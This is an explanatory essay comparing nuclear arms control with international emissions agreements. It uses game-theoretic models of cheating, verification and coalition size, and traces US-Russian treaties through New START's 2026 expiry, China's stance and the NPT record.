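# Nuclear arms control and emissions limits compared: which is harder, and what the comparison shows about international cooperation

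## Two kinds of limit and why states resist them

Nuclear arms control and climate agreements both try to get states to limit something they value. Arms control treaties cap or ban nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear forces in 1972. Emissions agreements limit carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. About 150 countries signed a general climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emissions caps for industrialised countries. No world government can make a state sign either kind of agreement, or punish one that signs and then cheats. Researchers who study international cooperation have therefore compared the two for decades, and people who want states to limit advanced AI now look to both for precedents.

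Warheads and carbon dioxide do harm in different ways. A warhead threatens a particular rival, which often responds with warheads of its own, while the owner gets whatever safety or leverage the threat brings. A tonne of carbon dioxide mixes into the atmosphere and adds slightly to warming everywhere. The country that emitted it therefore suffers hardly more from that tonne than other countries do, but keeps the whole benefit of the electricity or steel that came with it.

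A government that resists a weapons limit usually fears ending up weaker than a rival that cheats, or hopes to end up stronger. Even governments with no wish to attack anyone face this problem because, as Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony.

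States resist emissions limits for a more mundane reason. The country that cuts pays the full cost, while other countries get most of the benefit. The cost is also hard to confine to one industry because producing any good or service releases greenhouse gases, as Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*.

### The basic terms

A binding limit is a ceiling or ban that a state accepts as a legal obligation rather than a pledge it may revise. Participation means joining an agreement and staying in it, and compliance means doing what it requires. A state has to comply only with treaties it belongs to, and it can usually leave one by giving notice. A country free-rides when it benefits from others' restraint without sharing the burden.

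Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties comply. Enforcement means making sure that cheating or staying out would leave a state worse off. Courts are little help with enforcement. A state can bring a complaint to the International Court of Justice, but a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) explains that nobody can force the accused state to defend itself there or to bear a penalty. Because no authority stands above states, an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it and no outsider wants to join.

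The remaining term, depth, is the one most often overlooked. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define it as the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. The Chayeses concluded that breaches come mainly from vague treaty language, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and that consultation and technical help work better than penalties.

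Downs and colleagues replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The counts are about equal, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and may choose ones they would have little trouble keeping anyway. In their worked example on tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, while even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. Those figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but a good compliance record is still weak evidence that a treaty achieved much until someone has estimated how much it required states to change.

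### Two games that look alike

In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the railways would cancel each other out and Britain would have spent the money for no advantage. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis, who quotes it, notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

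Game theorists have two standard models for such a choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, but if both inform, both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. The assurance game, or stag hunt, comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each would rather have his share of the stag, so nobody gains by leaving if the others stay. But a hunter who doubts that the others will stay may leave too, and then the hunt fails.

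The same dispute can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on what a state gets by arming alone. Suppose two states each choose in every period whether to arm. Each gets 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets T and the other gets 0. These numbers, like all those in the worked examples here, are only illustrations. If T is above 3, each state does better by arming whatever the other does, so the dispute is a prisoner's dilemma. If T is between 1 and 3, a state wants to arm only if it expects the other to, so the dispute is a stag hunt.

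Restraint in the stag hunt depends more on trust than one might expect. With T at 2, a state deciding once should restrain itself if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the payoff from being caught unarmed falls from 0 to −5, the required confidence rises to about 86 percent, even though neither side has become greedier. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. It also explains why some American analysts made a counterintuitive argument around 1960. They said both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a rival that could survive a first strike would have less reason to panic.

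Neither model fits every conflict. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that an analyst who sees conflict should first ask whether the two sides simply prefer it, and one who sees cooperation should first ask whether anyone had a reason to cheat. If both superpowers had preferred an arms race to restraint, no treaty design would have helped.

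### Two states and a hidden weapon

States have a way out of the prisoner's dilemma because they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Whether the threat works depends on how much a state cares about the future and how long it can cheat before the other side reacts.

Take the payoffs above with T greater than 3. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a state puts on a payoff one period later; at d = 0.9, a gain next period is worth 90 percent of the same gain now. Let cheating go unseen for L periods, after which the other side arms too and both stay armed for good. A state that keeps the agreement receives 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives T for L periods and 1 from then on, worth [T(1 − d^L) + d^L]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

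d^L ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1).

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived a condition of the same form for a continuous-time model. The table gives the longest lag at which restraint still holds.

| Payoff from arming alone (T) | d^L must be at least | Longest lag at d = 0.9 | Longest lag at d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 10 periods | 4 periods |
| 6 | 0.60 | 4 periods | 2 periods |
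| 10 | 0.78 | 2 periods | 1 period |
| 25 | 0.92 | none | none |

When secret arming brings only a modest edge, inspectors can be slow. At d = 0.9 and T = 4, they have ten periods to find the violation, but at T = 10 they have only two. If T is above 21, the agreement fails even if inspectors detect cheating after a single period. Arms controllers call a rapid move from compliance to a forbidden capability "breakout", and the table suggests why they worry about it more than about small violations. T is low for a few hidden missiles beside an arsenal of thousands, but it may be high for the first bomb in a region that has none.

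In Fearon's model, L is the time before the other side can detect or respond to the cheating, and response can be the slower part. Downs and colleagues, citing the historian Robert Kaufman, write that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s, and that domestic politics hindered its response to those it knew of or suspected.

Weapons are harder to limit than the table implies, for two reasons. The formula omits the honest side's loss when the other side cheats, which may decide whether a state dares to sign at all. It also assumes that there will be later periods in which to retaliate. As Oye notes, a surprise attack that changes everyone's options afterwards is closer to a game played once, so the threat of future punishment deters less.

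States can change both sides of the inequality. Inspection shortens L. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee a rival's intentions ten years on, but that it gives warning, which is much of what a nervous state needs. Splitting a large bargain into small steps lowers T, because cheating on any one step gains little compared with the value of continued cooperation.

### Ten countries and a shared atmosphere

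Emissions limits are difficult for a different reason, which is that each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each can abate, meaning cut its emissions, at a cost of 4.5, and each country that abates gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that abates alone loses 3.5, so it will not do it, even though the ten countries together would gain 10 for that 4.5. If all ten abate, each nets 5.5, for a total of 55.

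Suppose the countries can form a treaty whose members decide together what is best for the group and always keep their word. Four members would do nothing, because abating would bring each a benefit of 4 at a cost of 4.5. Five members would abate, because each would get 5 and come out 0.5 ahead. No member would leave, because the remaining four would then stop abating and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider would join, because it already gets 5 without abating and would net only 1.5 as a sixth member. The stable coalition therefore has five members. Their net benefits total 2.5 and the five outsiders' total 25, for a combined 27.5, half of what full cooperation would bring.

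The logic comes from *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which concludes from two different models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) gives the version with fixed costs and benefits, in which the number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. Here that ratio is 4.5, so the treaty has five members. Uncomfortably, raising only the cost can increase the number of members.

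| Cost of abating | Stable members | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In a group of ten countries, all ten join a treaty when there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating. When cooperation would be most valuable, two countries are enough to make cutting emissions worthwhile, and the other eight benefit without making cuts. A long list of signatories can therefore be a sign that a treaty requires little.

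The ten countries cannot deter cheating by threatening each other, as the two armed states did. Suppose one of the ten cheats, and the treaty requires the other nine to stop abating until the offender has made amends by abating alone. Each of the nine gets 1 while they punish, but would get 5.5 if they forgave the offender and all ten went back to abating. Every country knows the nine would be tempted to forgive, so the threat deters nobody. In a group of five, each punisher gets 1 from the same punishment and only 0.5 from forgiving, so the threat is believable. The problem does not arise with two armed states, because a state that arms while the offender makes amends by disarming receives T, which is more than it would get from restraint. Rearming protects the punisher as well as punishing the cheater, whereas extra emissions harm every country, including those that did nothing wrong.

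The model treats all countries as equal, which Barrett concedes they "most certainly are not", and real emissions are concentrated in a few large economies. The result also depends on the model's other assumptions. In the FAO chapter's version, ten countries choose how much to abate, at rising cost, and only three form a stable coalition. They raise total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, about 12 percent of the gain available from full cooperation, which would yield 200,000. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports the same ceiling of three for standard models of this type, but shows that coalitions can grow larger once countries also invest in green technology and can choose how long a treaty lasts. Penalties on trade with outsiders would also change the result. The model's exact number is therefore unreliable, but its finding that the incentive to stay out grows with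 what the insiders achieve is more robust.

Barrett also concludes that a treaty strong enough to stop countries leaving is strong enough to stop them cheating, because the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had never joined. Harstad holds that compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a cheat benefits from the others' good behaviour until they notice. Their disagreement partly reflects Barrett's assumption that every country can see what the others do, which is roughly true for a power sector but not for a secret weapons laboratory. Participation is the main obstacle when cheating is visible, but compliance becomes the main concern when cheating is hidden and the gain from it is large, because a state may then sign willingly and cheat.

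### Four meanings of "harder"

To ask whether weapons or emissions are harder to limit is to ask several questions at once, and the answers need not agree.

States may find it hard to agree on a limit because there are always many possible treaties, and even states that all want one may disagree over which. Fearon models this as two governments holding out for their preferred version. The more they value the future, the easier a deal is to enforce, but the longer they will haggle, because better terms that last for decades are worth waiting for. He adds that states seldom negotiate seriously over deals they expect to fail, so haggling can look like the main obstacle in the talks that do take place, even when enforcement problems have already ruled out more ambitious deals. Barrett regards enforcement as a bigger problem than haggling, since side payments can in principle leave every country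 better off if a treaty produces an overall gain.

Compliance with a limit may be hard to check. This difficulty, L in the arms example, depends on how visible the activity is, how quickly a violation brings an advantage, and how much access states will allow, since inspectors thorough enough to prove compliance may also learn military secrets.

Even when states can agree on a limit and verify it, they may find it hard to sustain. Members have to keep preferring the limit as governments, technologies and rivalries change, and no leader can bind a successor. Two armed states have to keep the gain from cheating below the value of continued restraint, while a large group of emitters has to keep members from leaving when leaving would save them money.

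Finally, an agreement may be hard to make sufficient, meaning deep enough and with enough participants to deal with the problem that prompted it. The members of the five-country coalition agree, comply and stay, but they still miss half the possible gain. Sufficiency also requires different things in the two fields. Two rivals that freeze their arsenals at least stop adding to the danger that comes from the number of weapons. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so countries that freeze their emissions at today's level still add to the stock in the atmosphere every year.

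## US and Russian limits on long-range nuclear forces, 1972 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, came close to the model of two armed states. Each was the other's main nuclear threat, and each could answer cheating by building more weapons. Yet for most of the period from 1972 to February 2026, they had agreed limits on their long-range, or strategic, nuclear forces: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers.

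The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits after the Soviet Union had roughly matched US strategic forces and begun to deploy missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The resulting agreements differed in what they counted.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, held at existing levels for five years | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |
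| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Offensive weapons |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Missile launchers and bombers, with lower ceilings for missiles carrying several warheads | Stored warheads and shorter-range missiles |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 launchers on each side | Warheads no longer on a launcher |
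| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 2,200 deployed warheads on each side | Launchers and stored warheads |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Stored warheads, short-range weapons, missile defences and new models |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because each side feared that a rival with a good shield could strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the US Senate refused to ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

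### How much of the fall in warheads treaties explain

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). The United States and Russia own about 86 percent of those that remain. Government officials often credit arms control for the fall, but Kristensen and colleagues object that the vast majority of it happened in the 1990s, which was also when the Soviet Union broke up and the rivalry behind the two arsenals eased.

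Between START I and New START, the ceiling on each side fell from 6,000 warheads to 1,550. The combined cut of 8,900 equals roughly 15 percent of the worldwide fall in warheads since 1986. This excludes the cuts each side made to get down to 6,000. But the two treaties counted warheads differently, and neither required the countries to dismantle warheads removed from missiles. Treaties can therefore account directly for only a minority of the fall. They may have done more indirectly, by making each government confident enough about the other's plans to retire weapons it no longer needed.

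The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number available to the world's armed forces is rising again, and SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, thinks countries will soon add new warheads faster than old ones are dismantled.

### What inspectors might learn

Under SALT I, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. On-site inspections came only with the INF Treaty, fifteen years later. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain states' reluctance to allow such access by a trade-off between transparency and security. The access that would prove a state's compliance may also show its rival where to strike, or how weak its other forces are.

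Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. In slightly simplified notation, a deal can hold without inspectors if

d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − k.

As before, d is the weight a state puts on next period's payoffs. The chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon is p, and the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded is q. S is what the deal saves the two sides together, compared with arming or war. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the cheat is caught or the new weapon is discovered. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. A state that could build the weapon quickly, or would gain a lot from it, therefore needs closer watching.

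Satellites and spies alone may make the chance of detecting cheating high enough to deter it. If they do not, the state has to admit inspectors, who must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. Suppose a state gains by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 60 percent, but any access that raises that chance above 40 percent also exposes the host's weak points. Then no level of access suits both governments, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

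In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting the weapon. In the less optimistic detection-lag model, a large enough gain from cheating prevents a deal even if inspectors detect it quickly. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman compare cheating under a perfectly monitored deal with the arming that would happen without one.

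The naval limits of 1922 to 1936, one of three test cases for the argument, fit it well. At Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, Britain, the United States, Japan and other powers limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription could expand an army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so outside observers could not tell peaceful activity from preparation for war.

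France wanted inspections on land because it feared German rearmament. Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and British ministers worried that if French inspectors saw the shortages, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, though the Admiralty thought these hardly mattered. The naval limits ended because Japan's government turned against them in the 1930s, not because of the Japanese violations that the United States missed. They lapsed at the end of 1936.

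The trade-off did far more harm in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so to protect the regime. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites such as Saddam's palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. That service had also hidden the weapons programmes. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

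Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is hard to establish because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their strategic forces but failed to agree. SALT I, which had similar aims, succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos reliably.

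The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered. It is less clear whether it is usually the main obstacle. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments must first want a deal, and that today's leaders have not been through a shock like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that would make them want one. They may also delay arms control in the hope of trading it for concessions on other issues. Some Russian officials, for instance, would want to save it for negotiations over Ukraine.

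### How little trust the treaties needed

The missiles that the INF Treaty later banned travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night, out of sight of satellites, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. From 1986 they worked on a narrower plan for close inspection of a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made at the plant.

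Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspection in the same years. According to the memoirs and Politburo accounts that Coe and Vaynman use, they decided that their generals were resisting mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and that American inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly affect the balance of power. On this account, Moscow could accept inspection without trusting Washington, as long as it worried less about what inspectors would find. The evidence cannot fully separate this explanation from one based on trust, because Mikhail Gorbachev was also changing much else in Soviet foreign policy.

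In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that doubt about a rival can make an arms control treaty more likely. A government that is sure its rival would cheat will not bother with a treaty. Domestic political volatility in the rival country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest that might shift its foreign policy, can make the government less sure. A treaty with strict inspections may then become worth the risk, even though nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

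For example, suppose a deal is worth 2 to a state if its rival complies, −4 if the rival cheats unnoticed, and −1 if inspectors catch the rival cheating. Inspections subtract 0.4 for the money spent and secrets exposed, and having no deal is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| 50% | −1.0 | +0.1 |
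| 10% | +1.4 | +1.3 |

At 90 percent the state wants no deal, at 50 percent it wants one only with inspectors, and at 10 percent it would rather do without inspectors. Vaynman adds that states that have been cooperating informally also respond to new doubts by writing down their understanding and exchanging some information.

Vaynman uses the INF Treaty as an example of a deal between governments unsure of each other. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. The two sides signed the treaty three months later. Political volatility can also bring in leaders who reject an existing agreement, as it did in Japan, so Vaynman's argument helps explain how limits begin more than how long they last.

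### Counting to 1,550

New START took effect in 2011, and its limits applied from February 2018. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could have no more than 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. The third limit made it harder to exceed the other two quickly, because a country with many empty silos could otherwise fill them with stored missiles.

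New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, whereas START I had counted each missile as carrying a fixed number. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20 weapons. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

Checking began with a database of its forces that each side declared to the other every March and September, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Notifications, of which the U.S. State Department listed 43 types, kept the database current between exchanges. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites follow it. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, and the two sides exchanged flight data from up to five missile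 tests a year.

Each side could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. Each could therefore make ten short-notice visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. The hosts declared the number of warheads on every missile at the base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as the number stayed visible, which eased the trade-off between transparency and security. Each side could make eight more visits a year, for a total of 18, to sites that held only non-deployed missiles, launchers or bombers.

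Inspecting only ten missiles a year can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Ten random inspections would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one overloaded missile, and two years of inspections would raise that to 88 percent. If the country has overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance in a year is about 10 percent. The inspections were therefore much better at finding large violations, which would have mattered most.

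Both governments took the inspections seriously. By early 2021 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Inspections had stopped in the spring of 2020, so the inspection total was almost exactly the maximum allowed, 36 a year for the two sides together.

The warhead limit constrained Russia more than the launcher limit did. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reported that in early 2022 the United States had 1,515 warheads on 686 missiles and bombers, while Russia had 1,474 on 526. Russia was 174 below the launcher ceiling, so that ceiling did not constrain it, but it is thought to have removed warheads from several types of missile to meet the warhead limit. The limits also led the United States to convert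 four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines so that they could no longer fire nuclear missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded their missiles and bombers as fully as possible.

### Limits without inspectors

The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. He said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. He also promised that Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

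The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in return. This measured response did not persuade Russia to end the suspension.

The U.S. State Department's last detailed assessment, the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), found that Russia had broken its obligations on inspections, data, notifications, missile-test information and meetings of the treaty's joint commission. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it slightly for part of the year. The department did not judge that the violations threatened American security. It conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads.

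Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote in a letter to the secretary of state (Mast, 2026) that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly violated the treaty" while the treaty constrained the United States. Russia complained that it could not verify that launchers the United States had converted to non-nuclear use would stay converted, although the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible.

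In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

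American officials wanted a broader agreement that would include China and also cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. One of them, Christopher Yeaw, counted strategic and shorter-range weapons separately for the United States, Russia and China, and complained that New START had covered "only two blocks out of six", RFE/RL reported.

If the United States chose to exceed the old limits, it could load stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarines would take many months, because each submarine would have to return to port. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads this way. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might win a race to add warheads.

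### Does arms control fail when states need it?

The strategist Colin Gray would have expected New START to end badly. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that arms control must fail between hostile states, especially when one of them is authoritarian, because hostility makes them want the weapons. Once relations improve, agreements become possible but matter less. Gray asked, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", a line Keith Payne quotes in a foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026).

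Dodge adds examples from a century of American policy to argue that the United States obeys even the "spirit" of its treaties, while its adversaries ignore them whenever they become inconvenient. The Soviet Union greatly increased its strategic warheads after signing SALT I and the ABM Treaty. After the Cold War, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and delayed new ones, but in her view no adversary reciprocated.

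Much of the record supports Gray. Most of the world's warheads were eliminated as the Cold War ended, and Russia refused inspections when the two sides had unusually strong reasons to reassure each other. The naval limits likewise lapsed before the war they might have helped prevent.

Governments have reached useful agreements even while hostile to each other. Reagan signed the INF Treaty four years after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire". SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so the Soviet build-up after 1972 shows the agreement's narrow scope rather than Soviet cheating.

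Gray's defenders can reply that Gorbachev had already reduced the hostility by 1987. But if they treat every successful treaty as proof that relations had improved enough, no case could count against the theory. Russia's conduct after 2022 is a better test. Russia apparently stayed at or near 1,550 warheads while the United States was arming Ukraine against it, although it may have had no use for more.

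### China and a cap that satellites could check

China has never accepted a limit on its strategic forces. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 620 warheads, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Chinese officials say the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. In 2024, China suspended arms control talks with Washington over US arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

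Inspections would also be riskier for China than for its rivals. An enemy that learned the locations of a few hundred weapons might be able to destroy most of them, but it would be unlikely to destroy several thousand. Weisiger expects a similar problem with small arsenals in South Asia and the Middle East.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits or timetable. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

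Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026) notes that China, Russia and the United States went further in 2022, when they issued a joint statement with Britain and France that also endorsed the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. In one hint of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate (*China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Arms Control Today, 2026).

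Two days after the summit, Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposed that the three countries discuss a mutual pledge. Each president would promise to stay at or below New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two did. The pledge would need no treaty or inspectors, only a statement from each country of which systems count. Based on Lewis's figures, no country would have to dismantle anything.

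| Country | Deployed missiles and bombers | Room below 700 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (September 2022) | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (September 2022) | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | about 492 | about 208 |
| China, if it loaded every launcher | about 642 | about 58 |

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this is a deal without inspectors, like SALT I, and it would avoid their trade-off as long as satellites can do the counting. Mobile missiles may be too hard to count this way, since they were the reason the INF Treaty needed inspections. In a joint report, a Federation of American Scientists researcher and Igor Morić of Princeton University argue that government and commercial satellites could now track mobile launchers too, if states agreed to help make them visible. Lewis himself says the counting rules fit China awkwardly, because many of its silos are empty and one of its bombers, the H-6N, is hard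 to classify.

The pledge would require no change at first, so compliance in its early years would prove little. It would start to matter if China kept adding missiles, or if the United States wanted to add its own in response. Like SALT I, it would not limit warheads. Each of the 400 deployed American ICBMs carries one warhead, and about half of them could carry three, so the United States could add about 400 warheads without adding launchers. Lewis accepts that his cap would not stop China from moving towards parity. He wants it to slow the competition while the three governments negotiate.

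## The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited two existing arsenals, while the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims to stop other countries from building their own. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

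The treaty's terms are openly unequal. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any, and accepts checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. In return, these members get access to civil nuclear technology, such as power reactors, and a promise in Article VI of negotiations on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

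### Nine nuclear-armed states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. More than 30 countries have explored acquiring them, yet *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts only nine nuclear-armed states. They are the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which left. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991. No country has tested its first nuclear weapon while a member of the treaty.

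This record does not prove that the treaty kept the number down. Countries choose whether to join, so the NPT may have attracted mainly those with no use for a bomb. Downs and colleagues illustrated this problem with their example of school orchestras. Sweden, for example, had studied building a bomb in detail for years but had largely given up the idea, partly because of the cost, before it signed in 1968.

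In several of the countries most able to build a bomb, American protection and pressure probably mattered more than the treaty. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on a US promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. South Korea began weapons work anyway in the 1970s, but ratified the NPT and dropped the programme after the United States threatened to withdraw its support. The United States also twice made Taiwan stop its weapons work. Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of American policy to the country's military, economic and civil nuclear power, and to a consensus at home that made its promises and threats believable.

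The United States put less pressure on countries seeking nuclear weapons when other goals mattered more to it. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, on American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being".

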